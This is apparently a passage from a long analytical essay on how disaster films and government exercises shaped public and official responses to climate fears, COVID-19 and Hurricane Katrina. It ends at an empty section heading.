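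The new intentions do not seem to have led to much action. In *Before and after the day after* (1986), a later paper on the telephone survey, Crossen, Smith and colleagues also examined communications to the White House, Congress, ABC and antinuclear groups. They found no sign that the film had mobilised a new movement.

### More concerned, less convinced

*The Day After Tomorrow*, a Hollywood film released in May 2004, starts from a real scientific worry that melting ice might disrupt the Atlantic currents that warm Europe. In the film, the disruption brings on a new ice age within days and buries New York in snow. Researchers on an American study of the film's effects described such films, in a grant abstract listed on Grantome, as a vicarious experience that could amplify risk for millions of people at once. They gave *Jaws* and *The China Syndrome* as earlier examples.

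For *Before and After The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), Leiserowitz surveyed national samples a week before the film's release and again four weeks later, adding extra people who had seen the film to the second survey. His later essay, *The Day After Tomorrow*, reports that 83 percent of viewers were concerned about global warming, compared with 72 percent of non-viewers. Viewers were also more likely to expect more intense weather and to believe that warming could shut down the Gulf Stream or cause an ice age. The Sierra Club's *Lights, Camera, Climate* notes that they supported climate policy more strongly and that more of them said their next car would be fuel-efficient.

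Leiserowitz controlled for demographic and political differences between the two groups and concludes that the film had an effect "at scale". But people of the same age and party can still differ in how much they care about the climate, and those who cared more may have been keener to see the film, so some of the 11-point gap could have existed before it opened. Even if the film caused the whole gap, it would have raised national concern by only roughly one percentage point, because about 10 percent of Americans saw it in cinemas.

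In Britain, Lowe, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *Does tomorrow ever come?*, avoided part of this problem by having the same 301 people fill in questionnaires before and after the film. They recruited people who had already bought tickets, in the foyer of a Norwich cinema. Most had come because they liked the trailer, and only 5 percent because they were interested in films about climate or the environment.

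Average concern about climate change rose from 4.20 to 4.39 on a five-point scale. About a quarter of the audience became more concerned, and an eighth became less so. Concern also rose about radioactive waste and the loss of species, which the film is not about, but it did not rise significantly about terrorism, AIDS or poverty. But viewers thought it less likely that they would experience climate change in their lifetimes. The average fell from 5.55 to 5.32 on a scale from 1, "absolutely impossible", to 8, "absolutely certain".

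The audience came out more worried about climate change but less convinced that it would reach them. Both shifts were small, and without a control group, answering the same questions twice may have influenced the results. Still, the fall in perceived likelihood is the closest these studies come to measuring discounting directly. The focus groups that Lowe and colleagues held a month later suggest how it happened. One man asked, "how can you freeze the world in a day?" Another complained that he could not tell where the truth stopped and Hollywood started, and that this weakened the film's impact. A third thought that the same film from the BBC would have made people wonder how serious the problem was.

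These viewers cared a lot about the source, whereas Green and Brock's students hardly responded to the labels on their story. The stories themselves may explain the difference. A murder in a shopping centre is believable whether or not it happened, so readers have little reason to check the label, but an instant ice age gives viewers a reason to question the film.

The Norwich result could also reflect misdirection rather than discounting. The question was about experiencing climate change, and the film had just given that phrase a new meaning. A viewer who now pictured frozen skyscrapers could reasonably rate the chance of living through it lower than someone who had been thinking of warmer summers and floods. Lowe and colleagues also asked how likely the film's version of sudden climate change was, and the average answer was 4.34 out of 8. But they asked only after the film, so nobody knows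 whether that belief had risen or fallen. The American result, in which viewers were more willing to accept that an ice age could happen, fits either reading, because people can come to think something is possible while doubting that they will live to see it.

### How long the effect lasts

Straight after the film, 44 percent of the Norwich audience said they would do more for the climate than they already did, and under 5 percent saw no point in doing anything. A month later, a few members of the focus groups had started recycling or were recycling more, but their sense of urgency had mostly gone. One said, "The feelings fade". The focus groups had only eleven members, who were probably keener than the rest of the audience.

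Web traffic gives a similar timescale. Leiserowitz and a colleague, Philip Solomon Hart, tracked visits to six websites with material on global warming and found higher traffic from 10 days before the American release until 19 days after it. Two research organisations launched their pages for the film on the day it opened and missed the first week of interest. The gap between the release of *The China Syndrome* and the Three Mile Island accident was much shorter than this period of raised interest.

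A story's effect on beliefs may last longer than its effect on mood. Appel and Richter reported in 2007 that the persuasive effects of fiction increase over time. One possible reason is that people remember what a story implied after they have forgotten that it was fiction. In *Transportation and need for affect in narrative persuasion* (2010), Appel and Richter treat absorption in a story, or transportation, as a state that leaves people's beliefs open to the story's influence. Green and Appel (2024), reviewing research on transportation, write more cautiously that stories change people "at least temporarily".

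### A film first, then the news

None of these researchers showed people a story and then told them about a similar real event. They measured the effect of fiction alone, which may be a poor guide to how it shapes reactions to a real event. A film could leave people's beliefs unchanged for years and still be the first thing they think of after an accident, while a film that raised concern for a month could later make a real accident feel like a scene from a film.

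A simple experiment could test this. Researchers would randomly assign people to watch a disaster film or an unrelated one, and some days later to read a report of a similar real accident or an ordinary news event. If the film amplifies alarm about the accident, seeing both the film and the accident report should raise alarm by more than the sum of their separate effects. If the film leads people to discount the accident, the increase should be smaller than that sum. Misdirection would be harder to detect, because researchers would also have to ask which version of the danger people now feared and what they would do about it.

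Jones and Paris came close to testing whether a famous story changes how people react to similar real events. They showed *The Hunger Games* to some participants and footage of protests in Thailand to others, but showed no one both. They also recorded who already knew *The Hunger Games*, so their data could perhaps show whether fans reacted more strongly to the Thai protests. However, their published analysis of earlier exposure covers only the people who saw *The Hunger Games* again and those who saw nothing. Protesters in Thailand had made the connection themselves. The *New York Times* reported in November 2014 that the authorities had detained some of them after they used the salute from *The Hunger Games*.

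## Why did so many pandemic warnings and a well-known film not prepare countries for COVID-19?

By the end of 2019, officials in Britain and the United States had rehearsed their response to a pandemic, and millions of people had seen *Contagion*, a 2011 Hollywood thriller about a deadly new virus. The epidemiologist Ian Lipkin, the film's scientific adviser, spent a long time getting the details right. According to the BBC's *Covid*, he hoped the film might help prevent a real pandemic.

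### The warnings before 2020

In October 2016 Britain held Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal for an influenza pandemic. More than 950 people took part, from 13 government departments, the health service, local public services and several prisons, according to the UK government's *Annex A* (2020). The exercise began in the seventh week of an imagined outbreak affecting up to half the population and causing between 200,000 and 400,000 extra deaths. Its organisers concluded that British plans were "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic", in a report that later became the UK government's *Annex B*. The government did not publish the report at the time, but Sally Davies, then England's chief medical officer, told a health conference that December that the country "could not cope with the excess bodies", according to Lambert's *Government documents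 show no planning for ventilators* (2020).

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran a similar series of exercises, Crimson Contagion, from January to August 2019. In the scenario, a bird flu called H7N9 had begun to spread steadily between people, according to a presentation by the City of Chicago (2019). Tourists carried it out of China, and planners expected 110 million Americans to fall ill, HuffPost reports. The draft *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise Key Findings* warned that the federal government lacked the money for a severe influenza pandemic and that nobody knew whether states could redirect their existing grants. HHS marked the draft "do not distribute". The final *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) is dated January 2020, when the virus that causes COVID-19 was already spreading.

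One of two public warnings that autumn came on 18 September, when the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, an independent body set up by the World Health Organization (WHO) and the World Bank, published its first annual report, *A World at Risk* (2019). The report called for seven urgent actions by governments and warned that a fast-moving airborne pandemic could kill up to 80 million people, according to a summary, also titled *A World at Risk*, by the vaccine-funding organisation CEPI. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Report highlights threat of a respiratory pathogen* (2019) quotes the board's complaint about "a cycle of panic and neglect", in which governments made an effort during each outbreak and forgot about it afterwards.

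Event 201 followed on 18 October in New York. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the World Economic Forum and the Gates Foundation invited business and government leaders to act as decision-makers in a fictional pandemic. The cause was a coronavirus resembling SARS, which killed 774 people in 2002 and 2003. *Pandemic simulation exercise spotlights massive preparedness gap* (Pearce, 2019) describes a scenario in which the virus starts on pig farms in Brazil and spreads to every country in the world.

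The Johns Hopkins center also helped compile the Global Health Security Index, which scored 195 countries on their readiness for an epidemic and came out that same month. The index warned that no country was fully prepared, but it ranked the United States first and Britain second, and politicians liked to quote these rankings. By June 2023 Britain had officially recorded 225,668 deaths involving COVID-19, or about 3,400 per million people. The American rate was similar. South Korea, which the index had placed ninth, recorded around 700 per million. The index mostly measured what a country had, such as laboratories, plans and laws, and could not show how quickly leaders would act.

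Most people never heard about these exercises. The British and American governments kept the findings of Cygnus and Crimson Contagion to themselves, so neither could shape public reaction when the pandemic began. Event 201 was open to anyone online, but the *Telegraph* appears to have been the only major British outlet to cover it, according to Full Fact's *Event 201 didn’t predict the Covid-19 pandemic*.

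The American findings did not get far within government either. Pulse Uganda's *Before virus outbreak, a cascade of warnings went unheeded*, a syndicated investigation, reports that the planning took place "many layers down in the bureaucracy" and never got enough attention from the White House or Congress. Some officials further down did use the lessons. In CNA's podcast *How New Mexico Prepared for COVID-19*, two people who worked on the state's response discuss how Crimson Contagion shaped it.

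### Preparing for influenza

*Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry chaired by the retired judge Heather Hallett, concluded that Britain had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". This is a clear case of misdirection, and the government's risk assessments show how it happened. They contained two worst-case scenarios for infectious disease. In the 2019 edition, pandemic influenza would kill 820,000 people, while any other new disease would kill 200. COVID-19 killed more than a thousand times as many people as the second scenario allowed for.

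The figure of 200 came from SARS, which had caused one confirmed case in Britain. The Department of Health's expert committee had called a new respiratory disease of this kind "likely", but said nobody could yet estimate its impact. The department still used SARS as its only model. Planners therefore had no reason to prepare for a new disease that spread as widely as influenza.

Hallett does not object to putting influenza first. Influenza caused several pandemics in the twentieth century and is still the biggest predictable threat of its kind. Officials also believed their influenza plan would work for other respiratory diseases, and used the slogan "ready for flu, ready for anything".

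The trouble was that the government's 2011 influenza strategy assumed it would almost certainly be impossible to contain a new virus, either abroad or on arrival in Britain. The aim was to cope with the consequences, including 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in as little as 15 weeks. On that assumption, there was little point in building a system to test huge numbers of people, trace their contacts and isolate them. Public Health England, the agency responsible, planned for what it called a "large scale" outbreak of a dangerous new disease, meaning a few hundred cases.

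Matt Hancock, health secretary from 2018 to 2021, told the inquiry that this "flawed doctrine" was a much bigger mistake than preparing for influenza instead of a coronavirus. Hancock had an interest in blaming a strategy he had inherited, though he had been in charge of it for 18 months before the pandemic. Still, the design of Cygnus supports his argument. Because the exercise began in week seven, participants never had to decide how to stop the virus from spreading at the start, and running the same scenario with a coronavirus would have taught them nothing more about containment.

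Britain had also rehearsed a coronavirus outbreak, so misdirection does not explain everything. In February 2016, Exercise Alice simulated the arrival of MERS, a disease that kills about a third of the people known to have it. In the scenario, three patients became 50 confirmed cases with 650 possible contacts. Participants discussed quarantining people in hotels and asked how South Korea had handled its MERS outbreak the year before. The exercise produced 12 actions, including a plan to expand testing and a briefing paper on South Korea. The Department of Health did not assign the actions to anyone, and nobody wrote the paper. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, first heard of Exercise Alice through the inquiry in the autumn of 2022.

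Officials had practised for a huge influenza outbreak and a small coronavirus outbreak, eight months apart. According to Hallett, nobody at the department or Public Health England combined the two scenarios and asked how Britain would slow a new disease that could cause a pandemic.

By June 2020 the government had also yet to finish implementing 14 of the 22 lessons about influenza from Cygnus. The board responsible for much of this work did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019, while civil servants prepared for Britain to leave the European Union without a deal. Two ministers, Oliver Dowden and Michael Gove, told the inquiry that the Brexit work had helped, partly because the government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff whom it could move to pandemic work. Brexit does not fully excuse the delay, because the board had originally meant to finish by early 2018, before the gap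 in its meetings.

### How preparation became reassurance

After becoming health secretary, Hancock learned about the board and about Cygnus, which had found Britain unready. He told the inquiry that he found this "reassuring" because there was a structure to deal with the problems. The mild swine flu pandemic of 2009, which critics accused health authorities of exaggerating, had also given governments a false sense of security.

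Hallett's second report, published in November 2025, describes the consequences. Hancock repeatedly assured the Cabinet that the country was well prepared, and the prime minister, Boris Johnson, was too optimistic that the virus would come to nothing, according to the BBC. Hallett called February 2020 "a lost month" in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report* statement. By then scientists knew that the virus had spread beyond China and was causing many more serious cases there than the official count showed. Johnson did not chair the government's emergency committee until 2 March, according to The Doctor, the British Medical Association's magazine.

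The British government advised people to avoid contact with others on 16 March and ordered them to stay at home on 23 March. Locking down a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by 1 July, according to modelling in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*. That figure depends on assumptions about how people would have behaved. The summary also says that earlier, milder restrictions might have made the lockdown shorter or unnecessary. The government had few alternatives to a lockdown in March, partly because Britain had no large system of testing and tracing.

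### Countries that had seen it before

Singapore, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Hong Kong were better prepared because of their experience with SARS and MERS, according to an expert quoted in the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's *Expert comment first report UK Covid-19 Inquiry published*. In 2015, an infected traveller brought MERS home to South Korea from the Middle East, and it spread through hospitals. The country quarantined about 17,000 people, and afterwards added isolation beds and developed a network of public and private laboratories that could expand testing quickly. In January 2020 it used them to find and isolate people with COVID-19. Taiwan, which had been through SARS, also expanded testing rapidly and restricted travel early.

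Britain had much of the same information. A British exercise in June 2003 had stressed contact tracing, quarantine and protective equipment. Two years later the Health Protection Agency, a forerunner of Public Health England, reported that countries had controlled SARS with tracing and isolation, without a vaccine, an effective treatment or a rapid test. But Britain had not had an outbreak of its own. After 2015, a South Korean minister who wanted money for laboratories did not need to persuade anyone that the danger was real. A British minister would have had to take money from hospitals that were full every winter, to prepare for a disease that had infected one person in the country.

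Experience can also mislead people. Britain had three cases of Ebola during the West African epidemic of 2013 to 2016, and responded by creating a programme for dangerous infectious diseases. Its new centres for airborne diseases had eight beds in total. During Cygnus, participants relied on their memories of the mild 2009 pandemic instead of consulting the plans. People who live through an outbreak tend to prepare for another one like it, much as people who know a story prepare for the events in it. South Korea and Taiwan were partly lucky that the next pandemic came from the same family of viruses as their last epidemic.

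The comparison also rests on a handful of countries, which differed in many other ways. Taiwan, as an island, could close its borders easily, but so could Britain. Most of South Korea's COVID-19 deaths came in 2022, after it had vaccinated most of its population, which suggests that containment had given it time to do so.

### What *Contagion* did

*Contagion* became one of the ten most rented films in 2020, nine years after its release, according to *Surfing uncertainty with screams*, an article on why people watch horror. Many of these viewers were looking for a story that matched what was already happening, as readers looked for *Futility* after the *Titanic* sank. The rentals show that people found the film relevant during the pandemic, but not that people who saw it in 2011 took the first reports from Wuhan more seriously.

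The best-known claim that the film changed a decision comes from Hancock. In a February 2021 radio interview, he said that the most stressful moment of the vaccine programme in *Contagion* comes after approval, when there is "a huge row about the order of priority". In the film, American officials have too few doses and allocate them by a lottery of birth dates. Hancock said he had insisted on ordering two doses for every British adult and had asked early for clinical advice on who should be vaccinated first. But he added that the film was not his "primary" source of advice.

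A former adviser confirmed part of this account, telling Sky News that Hancock "would keep referring to the end of the film", according to IFLScience's *The UK's vaccine plan was inspired by the Matt Damon movie Contagion*. Advisers had recommended buying 30 million doses of the AstraZeneca vaccine, but Hancock bought 100 million.

The political journalist Katy Balls gives a different account, in which Hancock passed along a draft AstraZeneca contract that lacked the supply rights Britain later obtained. The chief scientific adviser, Patrick Vallance, and aides to the prime minister spotted the problem and proposed paying for a British plant. According to a witness statement from the Vaccine Taskforce to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025), Johnson wanted to secure vaccines quickly because people were dying every day, and he hoped the first successful one would "have a British flag on it".

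Hancock's anecdote was also politically convenient, as Bush (2021) points out in *Contagion helped Matt Hancock out of trouble*. For most of 2020, Hancock had been one of the few ministers confident that a vaccine would arrive. Saying so would have embarrassed his colleagues, including Johnson, but mentioning a hit film did not. Bush thinks Hancock had no other politically safe answer, though he does not think the story is untrue.

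The adviser's memory is fairly good evidence that the film was on Hancock's mind at the time, but weaker evidence that he would have ordered fewer doses without it. If the film mattered, it worked as Daniel and Musgrave's theory of "synthetic experience" would predict, by giving a minister a vivid picture of a shortage nobody in government had lived through. It would have helped with a problem that Britain could still solve with money in the summer of 2020. *Contagion* also shows investigators tracing contacts and soldiers sealing off a city, but by the time ministers had reason to think about those scenes, it was too late to have the laboratories and trained tracers ready.

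Fiction may have helped some viewers cope emotionally. In 2021 the behavioural scientist Coltan Scrivner and colleagues published a survey of 310 people, conducted early in the pandemic. Fans of horror films reported less distress than non-fans. Fans of films about zombies, alien invasions and the apocalypse also said they had been better prepared. Scrivner and colleagues suggest that frightening films let people practise managing fear.

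The survey cannot confirm this explanation, because people who enjoy being frightened may be calmer to begin with. Scrivner and colleagues also relied on what people said about themselves. People who felt ready for the pandemic were not necessarily more likely to avoid infection, and the British government's problem in February 2020 was that it felt ready.

### How a warning became "proof" of a plot

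Within weeks of the first reports from Wuhan, people were asking whether the organisers of Event 201, a pandemic exercise, had predicted the outbreak. The organisers responded on 24 January 2020 in the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Statement about nCoV and our pandemic exercise* (2020), explaining that they had modelled a fictional coronavirus pandemic and had explicitly said it was not a prediction. Some people went further and claimed that the organisers had planned the outbreak. *Plandemic: Indoctornation*, a conspiracy film released that August, used Event 201 as evidence.

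Planners run many exercises and choose likely scenarios, so an occasional match with a later event is to be expected, as it is with disaster fiction. Jimmy Whitworth, an expert on infectious diseases, told the British inquiry that a coronavirus pandemic had been a "reasonable bet" before 2020. Other exercises covered different threats, such as one at Johns Hopkins in 2001 about a smallpox attack on American shopping malls. Even Event 201 got the origin wrong, which weakens the argument that the match was too close to be chance.

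The close timing and the people involved made the coincidence look more sinister. The Gates Foundation pays for vaccines, so anyone already suspicious of it could see a motive. Participants in an exercise also discuss what governments should do, so a recording of it looks like a plan once governments do some of those things. Filmmakers who imagine a pandemic that later happens look far-sighted, and they attract less suspicion because everyone knows they were trying to entertain.

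In a June 2020 Pew Research Center survey, a quarter of American adults said it was definitely or probably true that powerful people had intentionally planned the outbreak. That figure does not show how many of them had heard of the Event 201 exercise or found it persuasive. Many probably already distrusted its organisers and came across the exercise while looking for evidence.

Keeping the exercises secret would not have been a good solution. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Players for Event 201, a pandemic exercise, include global business leaders* (2019) announced the exercise and its livestream three days in advance, which is evidence against a plot. The British government kept the Cygnus report private, and the Local Government Association obtained it only after another organisation went to court in 2020. By then the government looked as if it had been hiding something.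 Hallett recommends that governments normally publish a report within three months of every civil emergency exercise, and a plan for acting on it within six months. This would give conspiracy theorists more material, but it would also let councils, care homes and nurses learn from the exercises.

### Whether the concern lasted

The pandemic did lead to some new preparation. The UK government has set up a Cabinet committee for resilience, brought more outside criticism into its risk assessments and designed a national programme of exercises. In autumn 2025 it held a large pandemic exercise called Pegasus. These reforms address several of Hallett's criticisms, but whether ministers act on what Pegasus found will be a better sign of change, because Britain had committees and exercises before 2020 too.

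International funding has fallen well short of what experts asked for. In 2022 the WHO and the World Bank estimated that the world needed to spend an extra $10.5 billion a year preparing for pandemics. The Pandemic Fund, which they helped create to raise some of this money, launched that November with $1.4 billion in pledges. By comparison, the British government expects its spending on COVID-19 to exceed £376 billion.

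The United States has since moved in the other direction. In August 2025 HHS began cancelling nearly $500 million of work on mRNA vaccines, the technology behind two of the first vaccines against COVID-19. In January 2026 the country left the WHO.

Public concern has faded as well. In the summer of 2020, about two thirds of Americans told Pew that the coronavirus was a major threat to the population's health. By early 2024, only about one in five said so. Much of that decline was reasonable, since vaccines and earlier infections had made the disease less dangerous to most people. But Pew was asking about COVID-19, and people who have stopped worrying about that virus may still worry about a future pandemic.

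## Why did Hurricane Katrina overwhelm a government that had rehearsed it?

Louisiana had rehearsed for a hurricane very similar to Katrina. For eight days in July 2004, more than 300 people, most of them officials, worked through Hurricane Pam, an imaginary storm that put New Orleans under water. Thirteen months later, on 29 August 2005, Katrina came ashore and flooded 80 percent of the city. Officials had already discussed how to provide help, but thousands of people waited days for it on rooftops, on patches of dry ground and in the Superdome, the city's sports stadium.

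### The storm in the magazines

Most of New Orleans lies below sea level, between the Mississippi River and Lake Pontchartrain. The levees that keep water out of the city also trap any water that gets in. Mark Fischetti wrote in *Scientific American* in October 2001 that New Orleans was "a disaster waiting to happen". In June 2002 the local newspaper, the *Times-Picayune*, ran "Washing Away", a five-part series by John McQuaid and Mark Schleifstein on what a major hurricane would do to the region. In October 2004 *National Geographic* opened an article by describing, in the past tense, an August hurricane that sent lake water over the levee, drove people onto their roofs and killed 50,000. The writer then explained that none of it had happened yet.

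The government rehearsed this disaster in an exercise called Hurricane Pam. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) paid for it, and researchers at Louisiana State University designed the storm. The imagined storm moved slowly, with winds of 120 miles an hour, and its surge, the seawater that a hurricane pushes ashore, came over the levees. The organisers assumed that 300,000 people would not leave beforehand and that thousands would need rescuing by boat and helicopter. *A Failure of Initiative* (2006), the House Select Committee's report on Katrina, puts the exercise's projected deaths at more than 60,000. The chapter *Hurricane Pam* in the Senate Homeland Security Committee's 2006 report on Katrina puts them at 67,000.

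The last warning came on the morning of 28 August 2005, a day before landfall. The National Weather Service office in New Orleans told people to expect "human suffering incredible by modern standards" and said that most of the area would be uninhabitable for weeks. Forecasters had been predicting the storm for five days, with what the House committee calls startling accuracy.

The predictions were least accurate about deaths. The House committee attributes about 1,100 deaths in Louisiana to Katrina. In 2023 the National Hurricane Center lowered its count for the whole storm from 1,833 to 1,392, according to *Levee Exhibit with Photos* by the campaign group Levees.org. The exercise had projected more than 40 times that revised count. A 2001 FEMA planning document had mentioned a possible 5,000 deaths in the city, so planners evidently had no reliable way to estimate the number. The weather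 bulletin was also partly wrong. It focused on wind damage to houses and factories, but winds over the city were probably weaker than forecast, and water did most of the harm.

The predictions were good on most of what rescuers needed to know. Planners had foreseen a flooded city, stranded residents, failing communications and local agencies that could not cope. They had expected pumping the city dry to take nine weeks, but the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds the region's flood defences, finished in 43 days.

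### The walls that fell too early

Pam's designers assumed that water would come over the levees but the levees would hold, as the House committee notes. This mistake turned out to be important because water runs over an intact levee only while the surge is higher than its top. Once a levee breaks, the lake can keep pouring in until the water is at the same level on both sides.

The warnings were all based on the levees being too small for the worst storms. Congress had authorised the system in 1965, after Hurricane Betsy flooded the city, and the Army Corps of Engineers designed it for a storm expected once in 200 to 300 years. Engineers compare this "standard project hurricane" to a moderate category 3 storm on the five-category scale. Anyone who knew this could predict that a category 4 or 5 storm would send water over the top.

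Central New Orleans flooded in a different way, when floodwalls failed along the canals that drain rainwater to the lake. These concrete walls stand on earth banks and are held up by steel sheets driven into the ground. At the 17th Street Canal, rising water pushed the wall outwards and opened a gap between the wall and the bank on the canal side. Water rushed into the gap and pressed on the steel below ground. A weak layer of clay under the bank then gave way, and the whole section slid sideways. Two more stretches failed on the London Avenue Canal, apparently because of unstable sand and clay beneath them.

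Scientists agree that the lake had not risen over these walls before they fell, according to *Why the New Orleans Levees Failed*, the Senate committee's chapter on the engineering. Ivor van Heerden, the Louisiana State University scientist who helped design Pam, said the surge in the lake had not exceeded what the system was supposed to withstand. These three breaches flooded the business district, several large residential areas and the streets around the Superdome. Much of the misery shown on television that week happened in these areas.

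The Corps' own investigators said the original design had not anticipated this kind of failure. Raymond Seed and Robert Bea, engineers on a rival team sponsored by the National Science Foundation, disagreed. In 1985 the Corps had built a test levee and wall near Morgan City, Louisiana, to imitate conditions in the canals. Seed and Bea say the test predicted exactly what happened at 17th Street. If they are right, there was a warning of this part of the disaster too, but it came from an engineering test instead of a newspaper series. The people who planned the exercise don't seem to have known about the test.

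East of the centre, the warnings were much closer to what happened. In New Orleans East, the Lower Ninth Ward and neighbouring St. Bernard Parish, the surge did flow over the walls, washing away the soil behind them until many collapsed. *New Orleans' flood protection system* (2014), by the local news site The Lens, counts about 50 breaches across the region and says that an overwhelming surge did not cause most of them. The Senate committee and Seed both attribute most breaches to overtopping. Seed's team inspected the sites, so its account is probably the better one. But a levee can survive overtopping. One engineering report that the committee reviewed found that cheap additions, such as broken stone or concrete slabs on the dry side, would probably have prevented some of the failures.

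How the water got in mattered far more to anyone who could have strengthened the defences beforehand than to someone organising rescue boats. People who believe the danger is a storm too big for the levees will ask for taller levees or better evacuation plans. They have less reason to ask whether the existing walls can hold back the water they were built for. Residents near the 17th Street Canal said water had been seeping into their yards for months before Katrina. National Public Radio found work orders showing that the city's water board had visited the spot several times, but both the Corps and the levee district said nobody had reported seepage to them.

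The familiar story of water coming over the levees during the storm was largely right as a warning, but it may also have misled people on the day. Katrina's centre passed slightly east of the city, and many people concluded on Monday that New Orleans had escaped. By then water from the Industrial Canal was 8 to 10 feet deep at a National Guard barracks in the east. The police department learned only late that evening that water was moving into the city centre. Confusion was likely anyway, because nobody had a system for detecting a breach and the storm had knocked out most communications. Still, people who expected the flood to arrive with the storm had a reason to relax once the storm had passed.

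### Five years to get an exercise

Hurricane Georges nearly hit New Orleans in September 1998, which led Louisiana's emergency planners to send FEMA a funding request in August 2000. They got no reply. A new FEMA director visited in 2001, expressed surprise that no federal plan existed and promised support. A contractor then gathered information for two years, but budget issues, staff transfers to counter-terrorism and disagreements about what to cover interrupted the work. Money for a full exercise arrived in March 2004, and the state had to spend it by the end of September.

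Planners normally write a plan and then test it with an exercise. These planners had only about six weeks to prepare, so they held the exercise first and hoped that its participants would produce the plan. FEMA also judged the first proposal too expensive, so the state dropped six of its 14 topics, including evacuation before landfall. FEMA officials later told the Senate committee that other studies had already covered evacuation, but almost nobody had planned for the aftermath. Senator Susan Collins, who chaired the committee, put more weight on the cuts. She said that the states had wanted to simulate an evacuation from a storm that broke the levees, but settled for a milder storm without an evacuation, according to Government Executive's *Funding shortfalls cited for setbacks in storm response drill* (2006). If so, officials considered rehearsing the kind of flood Katrina caused but dropped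 the idea to save money.

The participants left several questions for later meetings. FEMA postponed a meeting planned for September 2004 because it could not find $15,000 for travel. The Senate committee also blames Louisiana, which could have paid for the travel itself. The next workshops took place in late July 2005 and on 23 and 24 August, the week before Katrina. A second full exercise, planned for that summer, never happened, apparently for lack of money. By then FEMA had committed more than $1.5 million to the project, about 100 times the missing travel money.

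Officials also disagreed about what the draft plan was. Walter Maestri, who ran emergency management in Jefferson Parish, next to New Orleans, saw it as a contract. He expected to manage alone for two or three days until FEMA's lorries arrived with water, food and ice, but substantial federal help took 11 days. Madhu Beriwal, the head of the company that ran the exercise, called the draft a "bridging document", which state and local officials were supposed to turn into their own detailed plans. Scott Wells, a senior FEMA official in Louisiana, told the House committee that the state had agreed to work on six areas and had made progress in only one, medical evacuation.

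### A hundred thousand people without cars

Planners knew early on that many residents could not leave by themselves. A FEMA study in May 2002 estimated that about 100,000 had no transport. Yet when officials finally discussed buses at a workshop in July 2005, they recorded that transport planning was less than 10 percent complete. Joseph Matthews, the city's emergency chief, told them New Orleans had reserved buses but had too few qualified drivers. The group called for 600 buses and 1,200 drivers to be ready 50 hours before landfall. A FEMA official at the workshop thought they would need 5,000 buses a day. A contractor delivered a draft transport plan to FEMA on 27 August, two days before Katrina struck.

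These buses were mainly for moving people after the flood. The House committee judged that the mayor, Ray Nagin, and the governor, Kathleen Blanco, had adequate warning 56 hours before landfall, but they did not make evacuation compulsory until 19 hours before. Because the storm came at the end of August, people living on monthly payments had little money left for petrol or a motel. But lack of transport doesn't explain everyone who stayed. In November 2004, Shirley Laska of the University of New Orleans wrote about surveys of people who could have left before earlier storms but did not. Two thirds of them had felt safe at home.

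The exercise did help some people. State officials used it to improve their plan to use both sides of the motorways for outbound traffic, and more than 1.2 million people left in the 48 hours before the storm. Doctors used triage centres planned in the workshops. Search teams followed Pam's method of taking people from their roofs to the nearest high ground, where buses were supposed to collect them. Often no buses came, and those rescued spent days there without food or water.

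### Imagination or initiative

In the days before landfall, officials repeatedly turned to the exercise. FEMA's director, Michael Brown, recalled that copies of the Pam plan were "all over FEMA". On the morning of 27 August, FEMA staff wrote in slides that Katrina's effects would exceed those of the exercise. The next night, a manager at the national coordination centre read the plan with colleagues and reported that it assigned federal agencies tasks that nobody had started. These officials remembered the warning and believed it, but they had too little time left, and many of the arrangements the plan depended on did not exist.

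The House committee summed this up by calling Katrina "a failure of initiative", in contrast to the attacks of 11 September 2001, which an official commission had blamed above all on a failure of imagination. The phrase caught on, and the Independent Levee Investigation Team's *Organized for Failure* (2006) quotes the comparison at the head of its chapter on institutions.

The contrast describes the emergency response well. It also applies to the canal walls, even though the exercise left out the possibility that they would break. The Corps had foreseen that the lake could come up the canals and had once proposed gates at their mouths to keep it out. The agency that ran the city's pumps feared that it would not be able to pump water through the gates, so the Corps lined the canals with walls instead. Seed told the Senate committee that some of the bodies involved were not on speaking terms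 and that "no one is in charge".

The House committee wrote in its preface that the crisis was "not only predictable, it was predicted", but in its summary it said that nobody anticipated the scale of the destruction, though many should have. FEMA's slides contradict the second statement. Officials had a very clear picture of the flood, but they had no agreement, backed by money and vehicles, about who would do what.

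### "I don't think anybody anticipated"

On 30 August the *Times-Picayune* called Katrina "the storm we've always feared". Two days later President George W. Bush said on *Good Morning America*, "I don't think anybody anticipated the breach of the levees." Salon (2005) replied the same day with press warnings it had found in about five minutes of searching. It conceded that Bush might have been distinguishing a breach from water running over the top of the levees.

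Even with that distinction, Bush was wrong. In 2000 the Corps had written a plan for draining the city that allowed for "perhaps complete breaches". On 12 September Bush said that there had of course been plans in case a levee broke (*Remarks on the Aftermath of Hurricane Katrina and an Exchange With Reporters*, 2005). He explained that he had meant the relief people felt on Monday, when he too thought the city had "dodged a bullet". That is a believable account of Monday's mood, but it is hard to read that meaning into his original sentence. When a reporter suggested that FEMA had let people down, Bush said there would be plenty of time for "the blame game".

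Over the next six months, much of the argument was about who had told the White House what. In January Salon's *A hole in the president's Katrina defense* (2006) repeated a *New York Times* report that the Department of Homeland Security had warned the White House. On 1 March an Associated Press story, which CBS News ran as *Bush Knew Of Katrina's Wrath Day Prior* (2006), described a video of officials briefing Bush the day before landfall and said they had warned him that the storm could breach the levees. Two days later the Associated Press clarified, in a note CBS News reprinted, that the officials had warned of water overrunning the levees, not of the levees breaking.

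The monitoring group Media Matters, a persistent critic of the administration's defenders, called the clarification misleading. It quoted Max Mayfield, director of the National Hurricane Center, telling the briefing that whether the levees would be topped was "a very, very grave concern". The White House (2006) pointed out that Governor Blanco had told it on 29 August that the levee had not been breached at that point.

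Overtopping alone had flooded the whole city in the exercise, so the difference between overtopping and breaching could not excuse a government for being unready. It was a good reason to ask why walls had fallen under a load they were meant to bear, but politicians and reporters mostly used it to settle whether the president had told the truth.

### Whom people blamed

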